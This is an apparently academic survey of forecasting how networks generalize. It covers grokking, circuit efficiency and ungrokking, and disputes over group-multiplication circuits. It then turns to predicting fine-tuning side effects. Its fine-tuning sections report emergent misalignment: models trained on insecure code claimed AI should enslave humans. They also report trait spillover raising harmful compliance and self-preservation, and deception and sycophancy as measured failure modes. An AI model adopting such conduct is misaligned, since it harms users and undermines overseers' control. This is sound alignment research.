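The second frequency widens the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one from 0.38 to 1.60. With a modulus of 113, a single frequency would give the best wrong answer a score of 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from the right answer's score of 1. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

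Ablations supported this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 percent. Under this account, only ten directions in the MLP layer matter, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, and removing only these raised it to 5.27, worse than random guessing (4.73). If the account had left out something important, removing everything else should have made the network worse.

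The five frequencies also let Nanda and colleagues trace what happened during training. They measured how well each earlier snapshot of the network did with only these frequencies and how well it did without them. The network memorized the sums until about epoch 1,400. Over the next 8,000 epochs the rotation mechanism grew steadily, but accuracy on new sums stayed low. Then the remains of memorization disappeared, and accuracy on new sums jumped.

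This analysis could be done only after training, because it needed the frequencies of the finished network. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the jump will happen. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually build such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier snapshots.

### A critical amount of data

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed a theory that does make predictions about new training runs. It starts from weight decay. Training minimizes

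error on the examples + (α/2)·P²

where P is the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and α is the strength of the weight decay. Once a network gets every example right, it can reduce the error further by giving larger logits to the right answers, but this usually takes larger weights. Training therefore tends to strengthen whichever circuit produces a given logit with smaller weights. Varma and colleagues call such a circuit more efficient.

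One explanation of grokking is that a network can learn two kinds of circuit, one that memorizes the training examples and one that works for every sum. If the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network memorizes first and then shifts its weights to the general circuit. In a simulation with two lookup tables of adjustable strength, grokking disappeared when the general table was less efficient, because it never replaced the memorizing one. It also disappeared when both tables were equally quick to learn, because accuracy on new inputs then improved right away.

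The general circuit already gives the right answer on a new training example, so it needs no extra weight, but the memorizing circuit has to store the example. Suppose that producing a certain logit takes weights of size 30 in the general circuit and 10 + D/100 in the memorizing one, where D is the number of training examples. With 500 examples, the memorizing circuit needs smaller weights (15 against 30). With 8,000 examples, it needs much larger ones (90 against 30). The two are equal at D = 2,000, which is the critical dataset size in this example. Doubling α doubles the penalty on both circuits, so the critical size stays the same.

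Varma and colleagues used the critical size to predict two effects that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. In ungrokking, a network that has already generalized continues training on fewer examples than the critical size. Memorizing is now more efficient than generalizing, so the network should go back to memorizing and lose its accuracy on new sums. In semi-grokking, a new network trains on a dataset close to the critical size. The memorizing and generalizing circuits are about equally efficient, so the network may end up with a mixture of them and only middling accuracy on new sums.

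### How the predictions fared

| Prediction | Follows from the theory? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With more data, memorizing takes larger weights and generalizing does not | yes | confirmed, with large differences between random seeds |
| Ungrokking happens, with a sharp threshold | yes | accuracy on new sums fell from 100 percent to nearly zero |
| Weight decay doesn't affect accuracy after ungrokking | yes | the curves for different strengths almost coincided |
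| Semi-grokking happens | no, but the theory allows it | at least 6 of 200 runs |

Testing the first prediction required networks with only one kind of circuit. Training on sums with random answers, which no rule can predict, produced memorizing networks, and training on large datasets produced generalizing ones.

To test ungrokking, the researchers trained networks on all the sums and then continued training them on small subsets. Someone who knew only that the network answered every remaining example correctly would probably have forecast no change. Catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose old skills when they train on new data, is a better baseline. It could suggest some decline, although here the researchers removed examples rather than adding new ones. It gives no reason to expect a sharp threshold that doesn't depend on weight decay. On nine other tasks, ungrokking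 appeared in many cases, and the threshold was mostly independent of weight decay.

Semi-grokking was harder to find. Networks take far longer to grok as the dataset shrinks, and the critical size is well below the smallest dataset on which anyone had demonstrated grokking. Varma and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. They hoped that the two circuits would be evenly matched in some of the networks. One of the successful runs ended at 83 percent accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully, which the theory had not predicted.

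According to the paper, ungrokking and its independence from weight decay were predictions in the strict sense, while semi-grokking was one of two outcomes the theory allowed. Grokking was already known, so explaining it is weaker evidence.

The theory also didn't predict the threshold's value, and an appendix shows a problem with assuming a single threshold. Networks that ungrokked ended at about 70 percent accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, but a network trained from scratch reached that level with about 2,000. If only the efficiency of the two circuits mattered, the starting point should make no difference. Varma and colleagues call the critical size an oversimplified concept, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds.

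They consider their theory's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation, because others have observed grokking without it. They suspect that gradient descent itself also favors small weights, which would make the theory incomplete but not wrong.

### Another way to add

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that networks similar to Nanda's can learn a different algorithm for modular addition. It compared an ordinary one-layer Transformer with one whose attention heads always give every position the same weight. Both networks got every sum right and arranged the numbers in circles. The paper calls the rotation algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

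The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies on the line through the center at 15 degrees, and so does the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 1. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line nearest to the midpoint. This fails for opposite numbers. The midpoint is at the center for both 1 and 7 and for 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. A prime modulus has no exactly opposite numbers, but nearly opposite ones give weak logits. The formulas differ by one factor:

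Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The Pizza network, unlike the Clock network, should therefore be less confident when a and b are nearly opposite. To make the difference easier to see, Zhong and colleagues kept one circle of each network and removed the others. The accuracy of the network with constant attention dropped to zero for certain values of a − b, while the ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. The Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in the constant-attention network's logits, and the Clock formula explained 75 percent.

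A further experiment mixed ordinary and constant attention in different proportions. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to learn the Pizza algorithm, and those with mostly ordinary attention the Clock. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the Clock. A new network's width and attention mix can therefore be used to predict which of the two algorithms it will learn, but only if it arranges numbers in circles. Only 34 percent of the one-layer networks did, and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Some networks also seemed to use both algorithms at once.

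The circuit-efficiency theory doesn't depend on which algorithm the network learns. It requires only a circuit that works for every sum and doesn't need larger weights as the training set grows. The Clock (rotation) algorithm meets these conditions, and the Pizza algorithm may too. A correct prediction of ungrokking is therefore evidence for the theory, but not evidence that the network uses the Clock algorithm.

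### The dispute over permutations

The same question led to an open disagreement about networks trained on permutations, which are ways of rearranging objects. Five objects have 120 permutations. The network receives two of them and has to name the permutation that results from applying one after the other. Permutations and modular addition are both examples of a mathematical structure called a group.

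In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that the networks use a general version of the rotation algorithm. One can assign a matrix ρ(a) to each permutation a so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the permutations. They proposed that, to combine permutations a and b, the networks multiply ρ(a) by ρ(b) and compare the product with the matrix for each possible answer.

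In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are the numbers 1 and −1. They think the units test for membership in cosets, such as the set of all permutations that move object 5 to position 1.

Suppose the right permutation, applied first, moves object 5 to position j, and the left permutation moves whatever is at position i to position 1. The combination moves object 5 to position 1 exactly when i = j. In the paper's example, the left permutation contributes 6 − 2i to a unit and the right one contributes 2j − 6. The sum is 2(j − i), which is 0 exactly when the positions match. The unit uses ReLU, which turns negative sums into 0, so it also outputs 0 when j < i. A second unit with the signs reversed gives a positive output in that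 case, so both units output 0 only when i = j. Enough tests of this kind identify the combined permutation.

Much of the evidence fits both readings. For instance, Chughtai and colleagues had found that the logits correlate with a quantity computed from the matrices, but Stander and colleagues proved that counting shared cosets produces the same correlation. They therefore changed 128 trained networks in ways for which the coset reading gives definite forecasts:

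| Change | Forecast | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse the sign of both contributions | no effect, since matching positions still give 0 | 100% |
| Reverse the sign of one contribution | failure | 0% |
| Exchange the left and right inputs' internal representations | failure | 1% |
| Replace negative sums with their absolute value, not with 0 | improvement, since one unit can now do the work of two | 100% |

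The last change lowered the loss from about 2·10⁻⁶ to 4·10⁻¹³. This is the most informative result in the table because, under almost any account, many changes could ruin a network but few should improve it. Stander and colleagues say the matrix reading doesn't predict this improvement. It also doesn't predict their observation that almost all units take only a few distinct values, one for each coset.

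Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both groups had missed and that largely reconciles their accounts. For permutations of five objects, the matrices can act on a four-dimensional space that contains five evenly spaced vectors, and each matrix rearranges these vectors. A unit in the network multiplies one of the rearranged vectors by a fixed vector, so each of its two inputs can contribute only five values. The network therefore does contain both the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues saw in its weights and the cosets, but it doesn't need to multiply two matrices.

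To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues used it to write a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. The minimum is valid even if the explanation is wrong, but it then tends to be useless, such as zero. The program ran three times faster than trying all the inputs, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 percent of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. The evidence is weaker for the other 55 percent, and Wu and colleagues describe their work as a step toward unifying the two earlier explanations.

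### What a forecast about training adds

Ablating a frequency tests what the parts of a finished network do, and the result doesn't depend on why the network learned them. Ungrokking tests a claim about why the network learned them. Like the forecast from starting weights in the toy example, that claim also applies to networks that nobody has trained yet.

Forecasts about training are also coarser. Circuit efficiency predicts accuracy on new sums after ungrokking, but not which wrong answers a network will give or which frequencies it will use. Chughtai and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about groups. They could describe the family of circuits that networks learn, but which circuits a particular network learned, and in what order, seemed arbitrary.

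The forecasts were valuable because they suggested which training runs to try. Without a reason to expect middling accuracy near a critical dataset size, few people would have trained 200 networks for millions of epochs on datasets that seemed too small for grokking. The forecasts saved little computation on any single run, because anyone can train another network this small and see what happens.

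### Beyond small tasks

Grokking isn't limited to Transformers or to arithmetic. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), some researchers attributed it to the Transformer design until others found it in simpler networks. Barez and colleagues write that controlling the size of the starting weights can produce or remove grokking on other kinds of task.

The sudden jump in test accuracy is harder to predict in a large language model. Varma and colleagues explain the jump by a gap between two kinds of circuit, one learned quickly but inefficient and the other learned slowly but efficient. They expect a language model to learn many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, that vary widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. Efficiency is also harder to define in a language model, because no single circuit gets all the training examples right.

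A related obstacle is that two networks may solve the same task differently. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) introduces a method for estimating whether two networks use the same algorithm without having to describe it. The method alters parts of each network that don't affect the task, then checks whether the two networks' internal representations are as similar to each other as to those of their own altered versions. On the name-completion task, the average score was 0.73 within one family of language models, 0.92 within another, and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier circuit studies. A high score could justify studying a small model in place of a large one. But the method requires knowing which parts of each network belong to the circuit, and Sun and Toneva tested it on finished networks, not on networks during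 training.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a mathematical theory of training, which it calls learning mechanics, is emerging and should make quantitative predictions that experiments can refute. Developers already use parts of this theory to plan large training runs. Scaling laws, formulas for how performance improves with more data, computation and model size, help them divide up their computing budget. Other results let them find good settings on a small model and transfer them to a large one.

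These successful predictions cover averages and totals, such as the overall error, and give little information about which mechanism a model will learn. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that theory has played little role in everyday practice so far, and they list tools for designing datasets among their unmet goals. They also expect their theory to fail in many small, handcrafted cases. Modular addition may be one of them, so the theory that works for large models may not extend the one that predicted ungrokking.

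## Forecasting what fine-tuning will do to a model

After the main training run, developers usually fine-tune a language model, often on a few thousand examples, to give it a skill or a manner of speaking. This can also change how it behaves in situations that the examples don't cover. The circuit-efficiency theory could predict such a change in a network that only adds numbers, because two kinds of circuit explained most of what the network did. A chatbot has far more behaviors that fine-tuning might affect, and researchers have only recently begun to forecast which ones will change and to score those forecasts.

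### A surprise from insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model about unrelated things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans and dangerous advice to users. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

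The training examples fit several rules, like those of the toy unit that could learn A or B. A model that writes insecure code and is otherwise harmless would produce the same training outputs as a model that harms users whenever it can. Two control datasets helped to show what favors the broader rule. One contained secure code, and the other contained insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned, so insecure code alone isn't enough. The model probably generalizes from what the answers imply about the assistant's intentions.

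Experts did not expect this. Owain Evans, who led the project, reported that before publication the team gave researchers a long list of real and made-up results and asked how surprising each would be. Without knowing which were real, the researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising. They didn't give probabilities, so their accuracy as forecasters can't be scored.

The data don't have to look harmful either. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and so did the most upvoted, though less. They also found that misalignment usually rose as training loss fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules on one dataset, looking for one that let the model learn the data equally well while staying better aligned, but none had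 a clear advantage.

### Forecasting failures from the training data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents more than 5,000 yes-or-no questions about the effects of fine-tuning. Each question combines one of 17 target models, one of 32 datasets and one of 16 failure modes, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make the failure meaningfully more common.

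Ten of the datasets each show one kind of failure in one subject area, such as finance answers that give a single price forecast without expressing uncertainty. A language model checked that a safety reviewer would not flag these answers. Six contain correct answers to factual questions. The remaining 16 come from two public collections of training data, some with failures mixed in at rates of 10 to 50 percent.

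Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models and measured the effects with 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode, each with one misaligned option among four. They asked every question 20 times before and after fine-tuning. An increase counts only if it is consistent across the questions and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. Suppose six harmless datasets raise a model's rate of sycophantic choices by 0.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the threshold is two standard deviations above the average. Then an increase must exceed 1.3 points to count.

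The five strongest models and nine datasets were held out for the test set, so every test question pairs an unfamiliar model with unfamiliar data. The failure became more common in 22 percent of the 426 test cases.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Each target model, forecasting itself | 0.448 |
| Frontier models, prompted directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| Open model, fine-tuned on the benchmark's training questions | 0.682 |
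| How often the failure mode increased in other runs | 0.713 |
| Frontier models, also shown the results of weaker models on the same dataset | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four signals in its prompt | 0.785 |
| The same four signals in a simple statistical model | 0.801 |

The frontier models saw a definition of the failure mode, 100 rows of the dataset and the target model's error rate before training. None of them did as well as predicting the same number for every dataset and target model. The target models did worse than guessing when they forecast their own results, but Chen and colleagues point out that these models are weaker than the frontier models, so they may be poor forecasters in general. Binder and colleagues found that some models could predict their own current answers better than other models could, but predicting how training will change those answers is a different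 task.

The best forecaster combines four signals, all available before the fine-tuning run:

- the failure mode's base rate, meaning how often it increased when weaker models trained on other datasets;
- a coherence score from 0 to 100 for how deliberately the data push a model toward this failure, which one language model gives after another has searched the dataset and written a short report on it;
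- a breadth score, which is the highest coherence score that the dataset gets for any of the 16 failure modes;
- the target model's rate of choosing the misaligned option before fine-tuning.

A logistic regression fitted on 2,336 cases with weaker models turns the signals into a probability. With its published weights, the forecast is 12 percent for a case that is average on all four signals, and 48 percent if the dataset's coherence and breadth scores are instead both one standard deviation above average.

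The regression's probabilities were also better than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the same signals. The regression's Brier score was 0.134 and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 0.206, where lower is better. Always predicting 22 percent, the share of positive cases, would have scored 0.173. So GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases well, but its probabilities were less accurate than a constant prediction.

The overall AUROC overstates how useful the base rate is. A developer usually wants to know which of several datasets will cause sycophancy, and the base rate gives all of them the same forecast. When Chen and colleagues compared cases within each failure mode, the base rate's AUROC was exactly 0.5. Adding the target model's starting rate raised the AUROC to 0.70, and also adding the two scores from reading the data raised it to 0.79.

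The comparison within each dataset is less favorable, because the base rate and the starting rate reached 0.841 without using the data, and the two data scores did not improve on it. Three of the four signals are the same for every target model, so the forecaster has little basis for predicting which models will become deceptive on a given dataset. Chen and colleagues describe the forecaster as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is. In the training cases, up to 40 percent of the variation came from the combination of model and dataset, although that share also includes noise.

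The two data scores are also highly correlated (0.97). Dropping the coherence score left the AUROC at about 0.80, so knowing that a dataset pushes toward this particular failure did not improve the forecast. This is consistent with emergent misalignment being broad. Across datasets, the breadth score had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failure modes that increased after training.

The results of weaker models trained on the same dataset are a strong baseline because they measure the data's effects. Chen and colleagues also scored a majority vote of these models, and it too did worse than the four signals. But for some datasets, only a few of the weaker models had been trained, which limits both the vote and the results shown to the frontier models. A developer who always tries new data on a range of small models first might get a different result.

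Multiple-choice questions are an imperfect measure of behavior. A model could pick the flattering answer from a list of four but not flatter users in conversation, or the reverse. In 15 percent of the positive cases from datasets with failures in them, the model's rate of choosing the misaligned option rose by less than one percentage point, though excluding the smallest increases lowered the forecaster's score little, if at all. The forecasts also cover only fine-tuning on sets of 1,000 example answers.

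### Training for one trait, changing another

A developer may train a model for a desirable trait and get an undesirable one. Hunter, Terry and colleagues call this spillover in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026). They studied 24 traits, including agreeableness, power-seeking and a tendency to claim to be sentient, in three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, which has had no chat training, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

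They brought out each trait in up to four ways. They asked for it in a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation), showed the model eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuned it on 50 examples, or trained it by reinforcement learning, where the reward was a rating of the trait by a judge, another language model. Then they measured all 24 traits again by having the judge score the model's answers from 0 to 100.

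Spillover from trait A to trait B is B's score after training for A, minus B's score in the original model. Before subtracting, Hunter and colleagues replace each score s with ln(q/(1 − q)), where q = (s + 0.5)/101, which stretches the ends of the scale. They then divide by a standard deviation to make traits comparable. Before that division, a rise from 90 to 99 counts as 2.0 and a rise from 50 to 90 as 2.2, so a small change in a trait that is almost always present can count about as much as a large change in the middle of the scale.

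Some of the side effects were alarming. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests (by 0.84 on average) and more punitive (by 0.62). Training a model to claim sentience raised its tendency toward self-preservation by 1.10, the largest such effect from training a harmless-looking trait.

The researchers then compared ways of forecasting the spillover from fine-tuning. The table gives the rank correlation between forecast and result.

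| Forecast | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for trait A on the same model | 0.58 |
| Average spillover onto B from all the other traits, on the same model | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for A on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning the model on data chosen to bring out no trait | 0.34 |
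| Correlations between human personality traits | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
| The effect of B on A, used to forecast the effect of A on B | 0.18 |

The third row is a baseline that ignores which trait the researchers trained. It forecasts, for example, that agreeableness will change as much after training for risk-taking as it does on average after training for anything else. Its correlation of 0.58 means a large part of the spillover is general drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, the drift was back toward the version without chat training, with a correlation of 0.88 across the traits. Almost any fine-tuning may undo some of the character that the developers trained into the model.

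Drift also makes the 0.71 harder to interpret. If the three models drift in similar ways, the results from two of them would predict the third fairly well even if the particular trait hardly mattered. Subtracting each trait's average spillover before comparing the models would show how closely their remaining results match.

### When repeating the experiment beats every theory

Claude Opus 5.5 made its forecasts without access to the results. In most conditions it had to reason from a written theory. One theory was that fine-tuning mainly teaches a style of writing, such as warmth or hedging. Another was that the model infers a persona from the examples and applies it everywhere. A third was that traits are directions in the activations, and spill over more when their directions are more closely aligned. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.35, and the best theories did no better than forecasting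 without a theory.

This is weak evidence against any one theory, because Claude had to turn a paragraph of text into numbers for hundreds of pairs of traits and may have applied a correct theory badly. The leading conditions also can't be ranked, because their confidence intervals overlapped. But the comparison shows that nobody has yet written down a theory from which a capable forecaster can predict most of the spillover.

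The forecast based on human personality was wrong about cooperation. In people, cooperative tendencies go with kindness, so the forecast was that training for cooperation would make a model more agreeable and more caring. Instead, both traits fell by 0.52, and the correlation between forecast and result for cooperation was −0.44.

The other two models predict the third so well that the spillover can't be mostly noise, so there is a pattern for a theory to explain. Repeating the experiment on other models predicts what will happen but, like using a surrogate, doesn't explain why. The forecast is also weaker when the training method changes, since reinforcement learning for the same trait on the same model predicted the effects of fine-tuning much less well (0.42).

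The three models also learned from the same 50 examples per trait, and the same judge scored them. An accidental pattern in the examples would produce the same spillover in all three. For example, if the cooperative answers in the training data also tend to go along with whatever the user proposes, all three models might learn to comply with harmful requests, and the cause would be the data rather than cooperation itself.

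Hunter and colleagues found direct evidence that the data leave such a mark. In an earlier version of the project, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary answers written by three other models, with no trait in mind. After training on Qwen3-8B's answers, Llama's traits moved toward Qwen3-8B's own, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini's answers and 0.38 for a Nemotron model's, which is no better than chance.

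Repeating the experiment is still useful in practice. Fine-tuning a model with nine billion weights takes far less computing power than fine-tuning one with 120 billion, and a system prompt takes no training at all. But someone must already have written the training data for the trait, and each trait and method needs its own trial. It is also unclear how accurate the best possible forecast could be, because each run used only one random seed, and runs that differ only in their seeds may not agree perfectly.

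### Forecasts from activations

A forecaster who can read a model's activations might not need trial runs. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi et al., 2025) proposes such a method. For a trait such as sycophancy, a language model writes pairs of system prompts, one meant to elicit the trait and the other its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the studied model's average activations for answers given under the two kinds of prompt, much like steering vectors built from pairs of examples.

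To forecast the effect of a training dataset, the team projects the activations for each training answer onto the trait's vector, then subtracts the projection for the answer the model would give to the same prompt before fine-tuning. If the projections average 2.0 on the training answers and 1.4 on the model's own answers, the difference is 0.6, and the forecast is that fine-tuning will push the model toward the trait.

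The team tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Datasets with larger projection differences produced stronger traits after training. The team also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations along each trait's vector, and this movement correlated with the trait's strength at 0.76 to 0.97. It can't serve as a forecast because it can only be measured after fine-tuning. As a control, the team compared each trait's strength with movement along the other traits' vectors. These correlations were 0.34 to 0.86, so part of the signal isn't specific to any trait.

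The drift that Hunter and colleagues saw in behavior may be one reason. In an earlier version of their experiment, they trained 24 copies of one model, each for a different trait, and compared how the activations had moved. In all 276 pairs, the two movements pointed in broadly the same direction, and a shared component made up about half of each movement. After they removed that component, the movements for traits that were opposites in behavior were no more opposed than those for random pairs of traits. Any forecast based on one direction per trait therefore has to allow for traits that are opposites in behavior but not in the activations.

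The natural black-box baseline is a language model that reads the training examples and rates how strongly each one shows the trait. The persona-vector team compared their vectors with this kind of filter on real chat data, and the vectors also picked out examples the filter had missed. That comparison was about which examples to remove, so it does not show that a forecast from the vectors would beat one that combines the language model's scores with the base rates from Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues also note that methods of this kind can't work for companies' closed models, because outsiders can't read their activations.

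Zhang and colleagues forecast which questions a fine-tuned model will misbehave on. They took the model's activations on each evaluation question before fine-tuning, projected them onto 150 random directions and squared the results. A statistical model using these 150 numbers explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation in how harmless the answers were after fine-tuning.

For comparison, the model's scores before any chat training correlated at about 0.3 with its scores after fine-tuning, which corresponds to roughly 9 percent of the variation. This figure is a simple correlation from a separate analysis, while the earlier figure comes from a fitted model. A better baseline would be a model fitted to the text of the questions alone, since activations reflect the wording of a question even in a random network. The fitted model behind the earlier figure also learned from the fine-tuned model's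 scores on other questions, so it can fill in missing results after a training run but can't forecast a run that hasn't happened yet.

### Which facts a model can build on

The clearest success in forecasting from activations concerns how models generalize new knowledge. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, asked when a model that learns new facts will extend them to cases it hasn't seen. They took a relation the model already knew, such as the continent of each city, and replaced each answer with a random animal. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tuned the model on sentences that gave the animals for some of the cities without mentioning continents. One such sentence might describe a fictional book in which the emblem of Paris shows a crab. Finally, they tested whether the model would also choose "crab"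 for Munich.

Every model learned its training cities perfectly, but accuracy on unseen cities varied a lot between relations. To forecast that accuracy, Mehri and Schütze trained a linear probe to read the original answer (here, the continent) from the model's activations for the city's name before any fine-tuning. Across 70 relations, the probe's score on cities left out of its training correlated with the fine-tuned model's accuracy on new cases at 0.87 to 0.92 in each of eleven models with 2 to 27 billion weights.

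The black-box baseline was recall, or how often the original model gives the right continent when asked. Recall correlated with later accuracy at 0.63 to 0.74. The probe's correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training examples and how often the names occur in public training text. So a model may be able to state a fact reliably but be unable to use it when it learns something new.

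The probe also predicted some of the fine-tuned models' errors. When a model gave the wrong animal for a city, Mehri and Schütze translated the animal back into a continent and checked whether it was among the probe's top three answers for that city. The probe's answers included the continent for 21.5 percent of the errors, compared with 8.8 percent when they shuffled the wrong answers among the cities. The original model's own top answers included it for 11.5 percent, compared with 7.3 percent after shuffling.

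This plausibly works because fine-tuning can use directions that already exist in the activations. If one of them separates European cities from Asian ones, fine-tuning on Paris only has to connect it to the word "crab", which also changes the answer for Munich. If the model instead stores each city's continent separately, learning about Paris doesn't change its answer for Munich.

The animal names are new labels for the continents, so a probe trained to predict "crab" or "zebra" would score the same as one trained to predict "Europe" or "Asia". The probe is therefore a tiny fine-tuning run. It learns the new relation from some cities, using the original model's activations, and is tested on others. Its success shows that full fine-tuning generalizes mostly where this much smaller version does.

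Repeated sampling can help a forecaster without access to the activations predict which facts a model will learn from fine-tuning. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to give the identifier codes of 800 medical terms. Before training, the model's most likely answer was right for 2.8 percent of the terms. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also sampled 50 answers per term, and counted a code as latent knowledge if at least one was right. The model learned 98.4 percent of the latent codes within 20 passes through the data, and 69.7 percent of the others. Latent codes took 2.9 passes on average, and the others took 11.4.

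Latent knowledge made the chance of learning a code on the next pass about 2.6 times higher, in a statistical model that accounted for how often the term and its code appear in the medical literature. But in a companion test on gene terms, the language model's answers changed from wrong to right for only 5.8 percent of the codes left out of the training data. Unlike in the animal example, each code belongs to one term, so there is no shared structure for the model to extend.

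### Can a language model forecast a training run?

Someone who understands training should also be able to predict how a run will go from its early part. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 682 real training runs, most of them from public logs. A forecaster sees the first 20 percent of a run's curve, usually its loss, along with the settings, a description and parts of the code, and has to predict the rest of the curve.

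The score, called skill, is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's error to the error from repeating the last observed value. If the last value is off by 0.10 on average and the forecast by 0.04, the skill is 0.6. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a negative score means the last value would have been more accurate.

| Runs | Best language model | Best method that extends the curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
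| Smooth loss curves | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Rewards in reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs posted by the public, with sparse logs | 0.31 | 0.07 |

On smooth curves, a method that uses no information about the experiment beyond the curve itself does almost as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, the best language model, because the curve's shape provides most of the information needed for the prediction. Rewards are noisier, and for them the description and code raised Claude Opus 5's skill from 0.33 to 0.43. Information about similar runs helped most. Also giving GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of the three most similar runs reduced its error on loss curves by 39 percent. Letting the models work as agents, with files, code and web search, mostly made little difference.

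A forecaster trained on past runs can easily benefit from near-copies of the run it is tested on, because researchers often launch groups of runs that differ only in a setting such as the learning rate. One method designed for such data had a skill of 0.79 when its training data included other runs from the test run's group, and 0.28 when Zhao and colleagues held that group out.

No method reliably predicted failure. The best language models distinguished runs that would fail within the next 2 percent of their budget from healthy runs with an AUROC of 0.73. The AUROC fell to between 0.61 and 0.67 when failure was 10 percent of the budget away. With one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, only one monitor caught at least half of the failures, and it used a quantity that was also the criterion for labeling many of the runs as failed.

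The models also have information about training that their forecasts don't reflect. Zhao and colleagues gave them two finished curves and two sets of settings and asked them to match each curve to its settings. The strongest models were right 82 to 86 percent of the time. When the researchers instead used the models' forecasts to match curves to settings, accuracy was close to chance.

### Changing the supposed cause

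A researcher can test whether a forecast is based on a cause or only a regularity by changing the supposed cause and checking whether the outcome changes accordingly.

Chen and colleagues did this with training data. Their forecaster identified which failures a dataset would encourage, and a language model then removed the rows that showed them. This removed 244 of 1,000 rows from UltraChat, a public set of chat conversations that had passed OpenAI's moderation filter. If those rows caused the failures, removing them should help more than removing 244 random rows. The table shows how many percentage points fine-tuning added to the rate of misaligned choices, averaged over failure modes.

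| Model | All rows kept | Flagged rows removed | As many random rows removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Removing the flagged rows led to less misalignment than removing random rows on two models, but more on GPT-4.1. Removing random rows also doubled the misalignment of Qwen3.5-4B. Random removal should not have that effect, so the variation between runs may be as large as the effect of the filter. In longer conversations, where an AI auditor tried to provoke bad behavior from GPT-4.1 over 30 turns, removing the flagged rows had no distinguishable advantage over keeping everything.

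The filter worked better when there was more to remove. With sycophantic answers in 10 percent of the rows, it cut the added misalignment by 26 percent on Qwen3.5-4B and by 59 percent on Nemotron. The forecaster can therefore find causes that are obvious in the data, but its success at ranking datasets is not evidence that it can find subtle ones.

The persona-vector team tested its directions more directly by adding the vector for a trait to the activations *during* fine-tuning, and the model picked up less of the trait. The team reasoned that a model already being pushed toward sycophancy doesn't need to change its weights to match sycophantic examples. Correlation alone would have given no reason to expect that adding the vector during training would reduce the trait afterwards.

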